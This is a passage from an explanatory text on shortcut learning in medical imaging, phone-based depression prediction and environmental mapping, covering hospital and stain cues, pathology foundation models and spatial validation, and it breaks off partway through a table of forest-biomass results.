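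However, pooling did not clearly harm the model's performance in Indiana. The pooled model's AUC there was 0.815, the highest of the three, although its confidence interval (0.745–0.885) includes the Mount Sinai model's 0.756. The shortcut may mainly have made the model look better than it was.

A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays and 95.6% of Indiana X-rays. The metal side markers were especially informative, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions each indicated NIH with at least 95% certainty. The regions are not fully independent, because the network's output for each one also depends on the surrounding area.

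### Equal disease rates

If the shortcut comes from unequal disease rates, making the rates equal should remove it. Zech and colleagues tested this with five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on familiar hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
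|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the score on familiar hospitals predicted the score in Indiana well. The gap between them narrowed mainly because the score on familiar hospitals fell. Indiana's score was also highest with equal rates, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of any real improvement is uncertain.

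Matching hospitals' disease rates by discarding images can remove a lot of data. To bring Mount Sinai's natural pneumonia rate down to NIH's, the researchers would have had to discard all but about 340 of its 14,515 pneumonia X-rays.

### COVID-19: one source for each answer

Pooling images from different sources is most dangerous when all the images from each source have the same label. Early in the pandemic, several groups trained models on COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and X-rays without COVID-19 from another. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), researcher Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", because a model can get every answer right by recognising which collection an X-ray came from.

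DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their COVID-19 X-rays came from a repository of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the others came from the NIH collection. The model did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

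They also trained models on the Valencia pictures, expecting fewer shortcuts because both the positive and negative cases came from one region. These models also did well on Valencia pictures and badly on the other dataset. The Valencia pictures still came from two collections from different periods, one from a single hospital and the other from several.

The researchers then looked for other explanations. Simpler models had just as large a gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 to a radiologist. They checked this in case the labels were causing the gap, since the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs.

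The researchers got more direct evidence by changing individual cues. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and an X-ray of a patient without it. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the patient without it, and divided them by about 280 for the patient with it. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top edge, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results show that the cues can change the model's output, but single examples can't show how often they determine it.

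Adversarial domain training, described in the section on camera traps, can't solve this problem. If all the COVID-19 pictures come from one source and all the rest from another, any feature that identifies the disease also identifies the source. Removing all information about the source would also remove the information needed to recognise the disease.

A held-out-site test can also miss some of these shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. The difference in patients' positions also appeared in both datasets. Some of the performance that carried over to new hospitals may therefore have come from these shortcuts.

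### Masking everything except the lungs

Side markers, shoulders and image corners lie outside the lungs, so masking everything except the lungs would remove them. As with the leaves in PlantVillage, masking would not remove differences that affect the whole picture. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that were each designed to detect one kind of cue. It found that differences in sharpness and contrast, which would remain after masking, could separate the COVID-19 pictures from the others in COVIDx, a popular public dataset. The same models detected neither cue in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, which suggests that careful collection can prevent a problem that masking would not fix.

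*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an earlier system by Bassi and Attux in which one network outlined the lungs and another classified the image. The classifier relied on areas that radiologists also considered important, but the researchers still found a bias between databases. Cropping closely around a lesion can also create a new pattern, because the lesion is then always in the centre. The section on position inside the image discusses this problem.

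### The chest drain

Some shortcuts come from medical practice rather than from a particular hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but it shows that someone has already found the problem.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on the NIH collection to detect pneumothorax. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled the test set's pneumothorax cases and found drains in 80% of them. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

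Patients without drains most need a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. An overall score based mostly on treated patients hides how badly the model does on untreated ones. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model might work well at other hospitals, because they use drains too, and still be of little use in an emergency department.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 alone does not prove that the model used the drain, because treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence from a comparison of men and women. Models detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than the other when the data had their natural mix of drains, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the data by drain.

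Balancing requires drain labels, which most collections lack. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find the problem without labels by grouping the pneumothorax X-rays according to the model's features. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in a group with many errors and 84% in a group with few. A person still had to look at the groups to see how they differed, and the method did not separate the important subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

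### The site-prediction test

Researchers used a site-prediction test when they trained a network to identify the three hospital systems. In this kind of test, a model learns to name the site an image came from, and researchers check its accuracy on new images from the same sites. To examine an existing disease model, they keep its features fixed and train a small second model to name the site from those features. High accuracy shows that the features contain information about the site.

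A site-prediction test can succeed even if the disease model does not use the site information. Suppose a model represents each slide with two numbers, one for the tissue and one for the laboratory's stain, and its last layer gives the stain number a weight of zero. The test could then score 100%, although changing the stain would never change the diagnosis.

Real examples show the same limit. In the experiment with equal pneumonia rates, the X-rays still came from two hospitals that a network could tell apart almost perfectly. But the hospital no longer indicated the disease, and the gap with Indiana almost disappeared. *Biased data, biased AI* tested a network trained on everyday photographs, so it had not learned any medical shortcuts. Its features could still be used to identify, with 70% accuracy, which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a tissue slide. A network of the same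 design, trained to classify cancers using slides from the same collection, reached 86%.

The test is therefore most useful for identifying a risk, which researchers can then check by changing the marks a hospital leaves on its images or by testing the model at new hospitals.

### Tissue slides and the limits of colour correction

Tissue slides from different laboratories differ visibly in colour because laboratories use different stains and leave them on for different times. Colour normalisation adjusts each image towards a common range of colours. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) tested whether this stops a model from recognising the hospital. They used slides of six cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with material from hundreds of sites.

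Without normalisation, networks identified the submitting hospital with an average AUC of 0.964–0.998, depending on the cancer. A model given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of this. Every normalisation method made the hospital harder to identify, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for all six cancers. Normalisation changed average colours more than it changed texture.

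To see whether stain alone could have this effect, the researchers took slides from one hospital and gave some of them an artificial stain. A network picked out the stained slides perfectly. Converting the slides to greyscale was the most effective correction in this experiment, but the network's AUC was still 0.934.

Howard and colleagues then measured how much the hospitals' marks mattered when models predicted something else. They compared an ordinary split, with hospitals shared between training and testing, with a held-out-site test. The figures are AUCs without colour correction:

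| Prediction from the slide | Cancer | Hospitals shared | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA gene mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Models could predict 56 characteristics when training and test slides came from the same hospitals, but could no longer detect 20 of them when the hospitals were separate. Accuracy changed little for characteristics with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade. The hospital was presumably just as recognisable in those cases, but the models had better evidence in the tissue itself.

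Colour normalisation reduced the share of characteristics that became undetectable from 36% to 17.5–27%, depending on the method. It therefore seems worth using, but it can't replace a test on held-out sites.

Some of the drops in the table may have causes other than stain shortcuts. Some mutations were so rare that chance could have affected the results, and keeping hospitals apart also lowers a model's score when it has learned a real relationship that exists at only one hospital. A test on breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most patients had African ancestry, gives more specific evidence of a shortcut. Models trained with the ordinary split wrongly predicted African ancestry there more often than models trained with hospitals kept apart, as expected if the ordinary models had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry. However, only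 three of the 20 patients in the test had European ancestry.

### Pathology foundation models

Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of tissue images without diagnoses. Developers use its features as inputs to a smaller classifier. A network that learns to represent any recurring pattern will also learn to represent stains and scanners, so the hospital can still affect the classifier's output despite the large training set.

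de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five hospitals. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the features of one model, Phikon-v2, with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type. The researchers also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar features. Only for Virchow2 did more neighbours share the patch's cancer type than its hospital.

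They then used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours, and traced its errors. If the hospital had no influence, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would have come from the patch's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. This shows that the hospital affects the predicted cancer type, which site prediction alone can't show. But a nearest-neighbour classifier can't learn to ignore part of the features, so a trained classifier might do better.

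*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, covering 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose staff worked on the study, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled a clearly cancerous patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. Correcting the stains or adjusting the features reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

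Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, separated two things that the site-prediction test combines: whether a model records the hospital, and whether the hospital outweighs the biology. For each patch, they measured the average distance to two sets of five neighbours. One set had the same diagnosis but came from other hospitals (distance S). The other had a different diagnosis but came from the same hospital (distance H). The margin is

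(H − S) / (H + S)

It is positive when patches with the same diagnosis are closer and negative when patches from the same hospital are closer.

On slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, simple classifiers could identify the hospital with 91–100% accuracy from the output of each of 20 foundation models. The models' median margins varied much more, from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 of the 20 were positive. The classifiers were 95.7% accurate for Virchow2, which had a median margin of 0.20, and 100% accurate for Hibou-L, which had a median margin of −0.44.

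The models' site-prediction scores were all close to 100%, but the small differences between them were still informative. The easier it was to identify the hospital, the lower the margin tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.94.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88–0.93 across three datasets and 0.64–0.85 at hospitals absent from training. Even in the best models, the hospital outweighed the diagnosis for some patches, so a good median does not guarantee a safe answer for every patient.

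Further training can make a model's features reflect the diagnosis more and the hospital less. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten foundation models to respond less to differences in stains and scanners. They measured the effect with an index from Kömen and colleagues. The index counts only neighbours that share either the diagnosis or the hospital, but not both, and gives the proportion that share the diagnosis. The average rose from 0.72 to 0.87 after retraining. In the lymph-node data, Phikon-v2's features grouped patches by hospital before retraining and by the presence of cancer afterwards, although none of the five hospitals in that data had supplied data for the retraining.

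Average performance on other pathology tasks also improved, even though removing a reliable cue can reduce accuracy. The index improved unevenly, however. On the lymph-node data, it rose only from 0.01 to 0.24 for the original Phikon, so the hospital still dominated.

### More hospitals, or the hospital's own data

Adding hospitals to the training data gives a model more examples of how irrelevant marks can vary. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more varied data were among the most robust in the test by Kömen and colleagues. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found that they coped better with new stains and scanners when training included even a small number of slides with varied stains.

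Models can learn hospital shortcuts even when their training data comes from many hospitals. The Cancer Genome Atlas draws on hundreds of sites, but models trained on it still learned these shortcuts because ancestry, mutations and survival differed from site to site. Developers therefore need to check how the answers are distributed across hospitals as well as how many hospitals there are.

A hospital can also train a model on its own patients, which may help. On Mount Sinai X-rays, a model trained there had an AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.695 for a model trained at NIH. On NIH X-rays, the NIH model had a smaller advantage, with an AUC of 0.750 compared with 0.717. Some of the local models' advantage may come from learning the local labelling rules, which would improve the score without improving the diagnosis.

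A model trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts from differences within it. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their X-rays apart with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. But the rates were fairly close and few of the X-rays came from the emergency department, so ranking patients by department alone would have given an AUC of only about 0.51. The shortcut could help a model far more in a hospital that used one machine for intensive care and another for outpatients.

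## Students' phones: predicting depression from movement

People with depression tend to move less and stay at home more, and a phone can record both. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tried to detect depression from GPS data, often with students as participants. Students at one university are fairly homogeneous, so a model trained on them might rely on patterns specific to that campus, much as a model trained on X-rays can rely on features specific to the hospital.

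In the well-known paper *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) predicted depression with an AUC of 0.82 among 57 students but only 0.57 among 5,262 people across the United States. This drop is poor evidence of a shortcut because the movement features contain almost nothing that identifies a place, and the researchers never tested a model trained on one group on the other.

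### From GPS readings to features

A phone that records its position every five minutes produces about 4,000 readings in two weeks. Researchers reduce these to a much smaller set of features before training a model. *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (Saeb, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes features that many later studies use.

Their method excludes readings taken while the phone was moving faster than 1 km/h. It groups the remaining readings into places, adding places until every reading is within 500 metres of the centre of its group. It treats as home the place where the phone spends most of its time between midnight and 6 a.m. Müller and colleagues grouped readings more finely and identified home using the hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

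| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Home stay | Share of time spent at home |
| Number of places | How many separate places the person stopped at |
| Entropy | How evenly the person's time is spread over those places |
| Location variance | How widely the person's positions are scattered |
| Circadian movement | How closely the person's movements follow a 24-hour cycle |
| Total distance | How far the person travelled |

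Entropy is calculated as

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i. Someone who spends 80% of the time at home and 20% at work has an entropy of 0.50. An even split between the two gives 0.69, the highest possible value for two places. Normalised entropy divides by that maximum, so the two people score 0.72 and 1, and people who visit different numbers of places become easier to compare.

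Müller and colleagues calculated 33 features for each day and summarised each by its mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation over two weeks. Another 38 features described the two weeks as a whole, for a total of 170.

### What relative features leave in

These features are already relative coordinates. If someone's whole trace moved to another city, the time at home, the number of places and the distances would stay the same. A model given only these features can't learn a rule like "at home if at km 10", the one in the earlier road example.

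Location variance is a partial exception, because Saeb and colleagues calculated it in degrees of latitude and longitude. Degrees of longitude get narrower towards the poles, so a 10 km trip due east covers about 0.10 degrees in Miami and 0.13 in Seattle. Measuring in kilometres would fix this.

A larger problem is that the rule for finding home, the reference point, fails for night workers like the nurse in the earlier example. The 2015 study included no night workers, but a sample of several thousand adults almost certainly includes some.

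Even when the home location is correct, the same movement measurement can mean different things. Müller and colleagues point out that a short distance for a 22-year-old in a city may be a long one for a 78-year-old in the countryside. People may also stay home because they are depressed, have the flu, have small children or work from home. Relative coordinates remove the actual place from the data, but the meaning of a movement still depends on the person's circumstances.

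### The students and the national sample

Both groups in the 2021 study used MindDoc, an app that asks about mood and symptoms up to three times a day. The researchers counted people as depressed if, over two weeks, they reported at least two core symptoms (low mood, loss of interest or fatigue) and at least two others. They trained models on a random 80% of each group and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this 100 times with different splits. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, did better than two more complex methods. Its average AUCs were:

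| Inputs | Students | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographic facts such as age and gender | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All of these | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The researchers then tested the model on nearly 200 subgroups of the national sample, looking for groups for whom it worked better. Each subgroup was defined by age, gender, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation, urban or rural home, or a pair of these traits. On average, the model did no worse on small subgroups than on large ones. Only rural groups were repeatedly among those with the lowest scores.

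Training a separate model for each subgroup didn't help either. The AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.52. Some groups were too small to train a good model, but the models for larger groups did no better. Grouping people by how they moved instead of who they were also brought no meaningful improvement.

### Two trained models, not one model moved

The scores of 0.82 and 0.57 come from different models. Müller and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on the national sample, training new models on some national participants and testing them on others. A shortcut in the student model could not have lowered the national score, because that model was not used to produce it.

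The 0.57 therefore shows that these features are weak predictors of depression in a broad population, at least for models of this kind. Lack of data is an unlikely reason, since each training set had more than 4,000 people.

A second large study had similar results. In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) followed 650 people across the United States for 16 weeks. Their best model, which used location, phone use and sleep, had an AUC of 0.55.

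They argue that the behaviours that accompany depression differ between groups of people, and give phone use as an example. Suppose half the people in a sample are young, and within each age group every depressed person uses their phone more than every healthy person. If even healthy young people use their phones more than depressed older people, a model that ranks people by phone use will correctly order every pair of a depressed and a healthy person from the same age group, but only half of the pairs from different age groups. Its AUC is 1 within each age group and 0.75 overall.

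In the real data, the model also performed poorly within groups, with an AUC of 0.46 among unemployed people and 0.45 among the uninsured, slightly worse than guessing. Differences between individuals in the same demographic group may matter more than differences between groups. If the problem were that time at home, for instance, relates to depression differently for people without a job, separate models for each group should have helped in the 2021 study, but they didn't.

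### Why the students' score was so high

The student score could come from a shortcut, from a relation that holds only on that campus, or from luck, and the experiment can't show which. Testing the student model at a second university would have helped.

Müller and colleagues favour the campus explanation. Students at one university follow the same rules and routines, so differences in how they move may reveal more about their mental health than the same differences would among people with unrelated lives. If that is right, the model learned a real relation between movement and mental health in those students, which should not be called a shortcut just because it is weaker elsewhere.

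A study of 48 students from one computer science class at another campus complicates this. In *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*, Saeb, Lattie and colleagues (2016) found that movement was more closely related to depression at weekends than on weekdays. At the end of term, the correlation between entropy and symptoms was −0.55 for weekends and −0.34 for weekdays. If movement predicted depression because students shared a timetable, one might expect the weekday correlation to be stronger. However, only 38 students had end-of-term scores, too few to establish that the difference is real, and students share a campus at weekends too.

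The small size of the 2021 student group is also a reason for caution. Each model had 170 features and about 45 students to learn from. Testing on other students guards against rewarding a model for fitting noise, and the more complex models did score lower. But all 100 splits reused the same 57 people, so the reported margin of ±0.03 measures variation between splits and is a poor guide to how another 57 students would have scored. If half the students were depressed, a standard formula gives a margin of about ±0.11. Even with that margin, 0.82 is well above 0.57, so chance is probably not the whole explanation, although the formula doesn't account for the instability of models trained on so few people.

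One of the most predictive features was the number of GPS records, and depressed students had fewer of them. The app made a record whenever it registered a change of location, so the count partly measures movement. It may also depend on the phone, its settings or how often its battery ran out.

The two groups also differed in when and how they took part. The national data ended in February 2020, while the student data came from the spring semester of 2020, when the pandemic closed American campuses. If some students took part after the closures, their movements could have related to their mood quite differently. The national participants had also all chosen to download a mood-tracking app. Many of those who counted as healthy may have had some reason to watch their mood, which would make the two classes harder to tell apart.

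### How strong the relation usually is

Early studies found strong correlations between movement and depression in very small groups. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, combined 19 studies with 2,930 participants, including the two by Saeb and colleagues. For three features, the correlations were:

| Feature | 18 adults (2015) | 38 students, end of term (2016) | Combined studies (2024) |
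|---|---|---|---|
| Circadian movement | −0.63 | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| Normalised entropy | −0.58 | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| Location variance | −0.58 | −0.43 | −0.17 |

The combined estimate for circadian movement was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.12. Total distance had the clearest correlation with depression, at −0.25 (−0.29 to −0.21). Time at home had a correlation of only 0.10.

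These correlations convert roughly to AUCs. If the feature and the symptom score both follow bell curves, and people count as depressed when they score above the median, a correlation of 0.25 gives an AUC of about 0.61, 0.17 gives about 0.58, and 0.10 gives about 0.55. So the national AUC of 0.57 is close to what the earlier literature implies for a single feature. Reaching 0.82 with a single feature would take a correlation of nearly 0.7. A model that combines features can do better than the best one alone, but many of the features measure nearly the same thing.

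The true correlations may be weaker still. Terhorst and colleagues found that 15 of the 19 studies had too few participants to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably. For most features, smaller studies also tended to report stronger correlations, a pattern that appears when small studies with weak results go unpublished.

### GLOBEM: new years at the same university

A real test of transfer is to train a model on some groups and apply it unchanged to another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *GLOBEM Dataset* with four yearly groups of students at one American university, from 2018 to 2021. The data cover 705 person-years from 497 people, some of whom took part in more than one year. Each year's study lasted a ten-week spring term. Phones and fitness trackers recorded location, phone use, calls, nearby Bluetooth devices, activity and sleep, and the students regularly answered questions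 about their symptoms.

The researchers tested 18 algorithms, including nine earlier methods for detecting depression and several designed to generalise to new groups. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of depressed cases and the share of other cases that a model gets right. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows a selection, in percent:

| Method | Same students, later weeks | Year left out of training | Across the start of the pandemic | Same students, another year |
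|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location features only | 53.6 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Behaviour patterns found by association rules | 69.1 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 |
| One model per sensor, then combined | 64.9 | 53.6 | 52.8 | 54.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 57.3 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Adversarial training by year | 52.6 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| Reorder | 62.6 | 54.7 | 52.5 | 57.3 |

Reorder, the researchers' own method, also trains a network to put shuffled sequences of behaviour back in order. It had the best score on data from a new year, but that score was 54.7%, which is still of little practical use. The method that scored best on later weeks fell from 69.1% there to 50.2% on the new year.

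This fall may involve a shortcut in which the model recognises individual students. In the test on later weeks, models were trained on the first 80% of each student's data and tested on the last 20%. A student who reports symptoms in most weeks will probably do so again, so a model that recognises the student can often guess the answer. After training on 50 days from each of the 705 person-years, a simple classifier matched new daily data to the right person-year 46.3% of the time. Like the test for recognising hospitals, this shows that the data contain identifying information, but doesn't prove that the depression models used it.

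Recognising a student would help a model predict depression in another year only if the student's habits and symptoms both persisted. The association-rule method scored 49.4% when tested on another year, so whatever it had learned about individual students no longer helped.

GLOBEM also bears on the campus explanation for Müller's result. All four groups attended the same university, yet the scores for a new year were close to guessing. A shared campus is evidently not enough to make depression easy to predict, although the pandemic makes this evidence less clear, since students' daily step counts fell by nearly half in the later two years. The tests didn't include a second university, so they can't show how much worse a model would do on a new campus.

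Shorter sleep and more frequent phone unlocking at night were correlated with more severe symptoms in all four yearly groups. These were the strongest consistent correlations in the data, but their absolute values were only slightly above 0.1.

### Comparing people with themselves

If the same behaviour means different things for different people, one remedy is to compare each person with their own usual behaviour. Xu and colleagues supplied a version of every feature that did this:

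normalised value = (value − person's median) / (person's 95th percentile − person's 5th percentile)

Suppose a student usually spends 60% of the day at home, and the difference between the two percentiles is 40 points. A day when the student spends 80% of the time at home then scores 0.5. For someone who always spends about 80% of the day at home, the same day scores 0.

The median is also a reference point that depression can shift. If the second student stays at home because of a depression that lasts all term, normalisation hides the behaviour that the model needs to detect. It can reveal a change in someone's state, but not that their usual state is already depressed.

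A simple classifier trained on 100 students could identify which year a student's data came from with 91.1% accuracy. Normalising the features made this harder but did not remove the differences between the year groups. It also had little effect on recognising individual students.

Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022) also tried to adjust for individual differences in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*. They combined data from 48 students and 61 people with schizophrenia, and aligned each new person's features with the training data. This improved predictions of stress for the people with schizophrenia, but not predictions of their sleep quality or of either outcome for the students.

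There is better evidence that changes in a person's own movement give some information about their symptoms. *A translationally informed approach to vital signs for psychiatry* followed 131 psychiatric outpatients for 16 weeks. The patients reported worse symptoms in weeks when they travelled less, divided their time less evenly between places or stayed at home more than they usually did. The effects were uncertain, and the confidence interval for time at home reached zero. Terhorst and colleagues found only three studies of such changes, and the methods differed too much for the results to be combined.

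Comparing people with themselves also avoids some differences between phones, which can be large, provided that nobody changes phone. *Cross-platform Prediction of Depression Treatment Outcome Using Location Sensory Data on Smartphones* (Sahoo, Shende and colleagues, 2025) used an app that recorded positions every ten minutes on Android phones but only after movement on iPhones. If someone travels for two hours a day, about 8% of the readings on an Android phone will come from travel, while on an iPhone nearly all of them might. A model that counted readings could therefore confuse the type of phone with how much its owner travels.

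The researchers filled in the gaps between readings and then transformed the features from both kinds of phone so that their distributions matched. This improved predictions of whether patients were responding to treatment. The best F1 score using location features and a questionnaire from the start of treatment was 0.67, compared with 0.69 using repeated questionnaires.

### Language models and a personal baseline

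In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge changes within a person without training it on other participants. They gave the system a student's answers to a short questionnaire, along with two weeks of sensor data from before those answers and two weeks from at least 50 days later. They used separate prompts to have the model describe changes in sleep, activity, movement and phone use, with a summary of published findings as guidance. They then prompted it to combine the descriptions, and finally to predict how the student would answer the questionnaire at the later time and, from that, whether symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened.

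The researchers tested the system on 124 students from GLOBEM and 40 from another student study, called College Experience. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Outcome | Students | Always answering "stable" | Best trained model | OAK-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | GLOBEM | 45 | 47 | 56 |
| Depression | College Experience | 40 | 48 | 52 |
| Anxiety | GLOBEM | 42 | 44 | 45 |
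| Anxiety | College Experience | 35 | 47 | 48 |

The largest improvement over a trained model was for depression in GLOBEM, with about 11 more correct answers out of 124. In College Experience, the four-point lead amounts to fewer than two students. The trained models also had little training data, with 290 pairs of questionnaires in GLOBEM and 93 in College Experience.

The steps in the prompts mattered. When the researchers gave the same language model the GLOBEM data and asked for an answer without those steps, it scored no better than it would have by always answering "stable".

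It is harder to tell how much the sensor data contributed. Every method received the student's starting score, which by itself helps predict whether the score will change. A student who starts at zero can't improve, and one who starts with an unusually high score will often have a lower one later. The researchers didn't test a method that used only the starting score. They also counted a one-point change on a seven-point scale as improvement or worsening, though a change that small may have no clinical importance.

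Because the system learns nothing from other students' answers, it can't pick up a new shortcut from the campus where it is tested. The published findings in its prompts could still fit students better than other people, since eight of the 19 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis specifically recruited students or young adults. Both test groups were also students, so it is unknown whether the same guidance would work for night workers or retired people.

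## Environmental maps: latitude and longitude as inputs

Models that map forests, soil or land cover often take latitude and longitude as inputs, whereas the movement features in the previous section described how people moved but not where they were. With coordinates, a model can score well by copying the nearest measurement. This works between measured places but not far beyond them, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on where people will use the map.

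### From field plots to a map

To map forest biomass (the weight of the trees on each hectare), crews measure trees on scattered plots. Mapmakers then train a model to predict biomass at the plots from data available for every location, such as satellite images, rainfall and elevation, and apply it to every cell of a grid. The same procedure produces maps of soil and land cover.

Many of these models are random forests, which combine the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is annual rainfall above 1,700 mm?"

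Nearby places tend to resemble each other, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) found in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* that forest biomass in central Africa is correlated over distances of up to about 120 km. Suppose a plot at km 10 on a forest road has 300 tonnes of biomass per hectare. A model that receives the position as an input can learn "about 300 near km 10" and do well on a test plot at km 11 without using any information about the trees. That rule doesn't help it predict biomass at km 200, where no crew has been.

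### Dropping the coordinates

In *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications*, Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2019) mapped land cover in and around a research forest near Marburg, Germany. They outlined 364 patches of known cover, such as beech, grassland and road, on an aerial photograph about 3 km wide. The patches contained about 185,000 one-metre pixels, and each became a training example. The 16 inputs included colours, texture, elevation, slope, latitude and longitude.

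The researchers tested random forests by cross-validation, which means dividing the data into parts, training on all but one, testing on the part left out, and repeating until every part has been the test set. In the random version, they shuffled the pixels, so pixels from one patch of beech ended up in both training and test data. In the spatial version, they divided the area into 20 rectangular blocks and left out a whole block each time.

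They also had a program choose the inputs. It began with the best pair and kept adding whichever input raised the test score most, until none did. The scores are kappa values, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Inputs | Random test | Spatial test |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | above 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Chosen by random test: latitude, longitude, elevation, direction of slope | above 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Chosen by spatial test: colours, texture, steepness | 0.87 | 0.56 |

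Dropping the coordinates and elevation lowered the random score considerably but left the spatial score almost unchanged, so the coordinates had mostly made the model look better than it was. The spatial score's gain of 0.01 is too small to count as an improvement, especially since the researchers chose the inputs using the same blocks that produced the score. The greater danger, shown in the middle row, is that a developer who selects inputs with a random test may keep the position and discard the colours, which a model needs in a new block.

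The maps differed more than the spatial scores did. A decision tree that splits on longitude produces a straight north–south boundary, and the map from all 16 inputs had straight boundaries that did not exist on the ground. That map also showed water in low-lying fields and a round patch of Douglas fir on the highest part of the forest. These errors disappeared when the model used only the inputs chosen by the spatial test. Elevation can influence which trees grow where, but here it also identified individual training patches.

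A second task, predicting how many layers of leaves covered the ground, gave a similar but weaker result. Dropping the location inputs and several others raised the average error from 0.96 to 1.12 layers in the random test but lowered it from 1.25 to 1.20 in the spatial test.

### Location without coordinates

Removing latitude and longitude may not be enough, because other inputs can reveal the location. Ploton and colleagues tested this kind of model on an unusually large set of forest measurements, from 11.8 million trees on more than 190,000 plots in five central African countries. They averaged the plots within each square kilometre and removed unreliable cells, which left 28,225 cells with measured biomass. Their main random forest received 36 inputs describing climate, terrain, soil and reflected light measured by satellite, but no coordinates.

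For the spatial test, they grouped the cells into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and left out one cluster at a time. R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass:

| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random, ten parts | 0.53 | 56.5 |
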